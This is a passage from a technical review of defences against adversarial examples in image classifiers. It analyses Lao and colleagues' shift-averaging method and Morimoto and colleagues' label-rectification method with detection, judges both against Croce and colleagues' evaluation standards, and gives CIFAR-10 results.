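Lao and colleagues' own method shifts the image by a few pixels in every direction. It runs each shifted copy through part of the network, shifts the resulting features back into line and averages them:

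$$\hat\phi(x)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}A_i\big(\phi(g_i(x))\big).$$

Here $g_i$ shifts the image, $\phi$ is the first part of the network and $A_i$ realigns the features. The rest of the network then classifies the average. With shifts of up to three pixels in each direction, $N=49$. The method needs no training, and the shifted copies can run in parallel.

The idea is that shifting preserves the object but disrupts the precise pattern of an adversarial perturbation. If the perturbation's effects on the 49 copies were unrelated, averaging would shrink them to $1/\sqrt{49}$, or 14%, of their usual size. In a vision transformer, however, Lao and colleagues measured average correlations $r$ of 0.09 to 0.41 between these effects, depending on the layer. If the effects are equally large, the remaining share is

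$$\sqrt{\frac{1+(N-1)r}{N}} ,$$

which gives 33% to 65%. Averaging therefore weakens an attack, but much less than the simple argument suggests.

The table shows the method's effect on an adversarially trained ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10. In the last row, the attacker knows all the shifts and uses the gradients from every copy. The "combined" column counts an image only if the network classified it correctly under all four other attacks that Lao and colleagues ran, including PGD.

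| System | Clean accuracy | PGD-100 | Combined | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 85.02% | 46.37% | 45.90% | 44.11% |
| With averaging | 84.93% | 55.17% | 53.68% | 49.78% |
| With averaging, informed attacker | 84.93% | 52.39% | 50.95% | not reported |

These results meet more of Croce and colleagues' standards than those of the other recent methods. The informed attack covers the whole defence and is stronger than the uninformed one, and the system still beats the network alone by about five points while losing almost no clean accuracy. But the most important figure is missing, which is accuracy under a version of AutoAttack that accounts for the shifts. The gain would probably be smaller under that attack, because ordinary AutoAttack already lowered accuracy to 49.78%, further than the informed attack did.

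Results for networks without adversarial training are harder to believe. Averaging raised the accuracy of one such network, an MLP-Mixer, from 0.03% to 65.38% under PGD at 8/255. This would make it more robust than most adversarially trained networks, so the attack probably failed to account for the defence. Lao and colleagues argue that attacks that do account for it are impractical because they need 10.6 GB of memory for one ImageNet-sized image. Many graphics processors have more than that, so this is a small obstacle for a determined attacker.

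### Correcting the label of a detected attack

Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, assume that the image is adversarial. They perturb it away from its current label until the label changes, then return the new label. This works when the original attack stopped just past the decision boundary, because the nearest other class is then usually the correct one. On CIFAR-10, one iterative attack moved images by an average $\ell_2$ distance of 0.270, while correcting them took a change of about 0.0008.

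The method recovered the correct label for at least 91% of successful attacks of seven types on CIFAR-10. It did worse when the attacker chose a class to which the network gave a low probability, since other classes can then lie between the altered image and the correct class. For one-step attacks aimed at the network's fifth most likely class, it recovered only 12.2% of the labels.

The same procedure produces a wrong label when applied to a clean image that the network classifies correctly, so the system needs a detector to decide when to use it. Morimoto and colleagues used a detector that measures how easily a further attack changes an image's label, since adversarial images tend to lie closer to a decision boundary. The table shows CIFAR-10 results for two versions of this detector, with accuracy on attacked images averaged over four attacks.

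| Attack used by the detector | Attacked images detected | Accuracy on attacked images | Accuracy on clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterative gradient attack | 94.0% | 88.8% | 86.6% |
| Attack that uses only the predicted label | 77.5% | 74.3% | 96.4% |

The first detector wrongly flags 13.4% of clean images as adversarial. These false alarms do more harm here than in a network with two branches, because the system responds to them by moving away from the correct label.

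The detector and the correction both rely on the attack stopping near a boundary, so an attacker who pushes the image further past it could evade the detector and make the correction fail. Morimoto and colleagues did not test an attack aimed at both, so their results do not meet the standards that Croce and colleagues set out.

The method would also give wrong labels to adversarial images that an adversarially trained network already classifies correctly. To avoid this, the detector would have to flag misclassified images rather than adversarial ones, as Pang and colleagues' rejection rule does.
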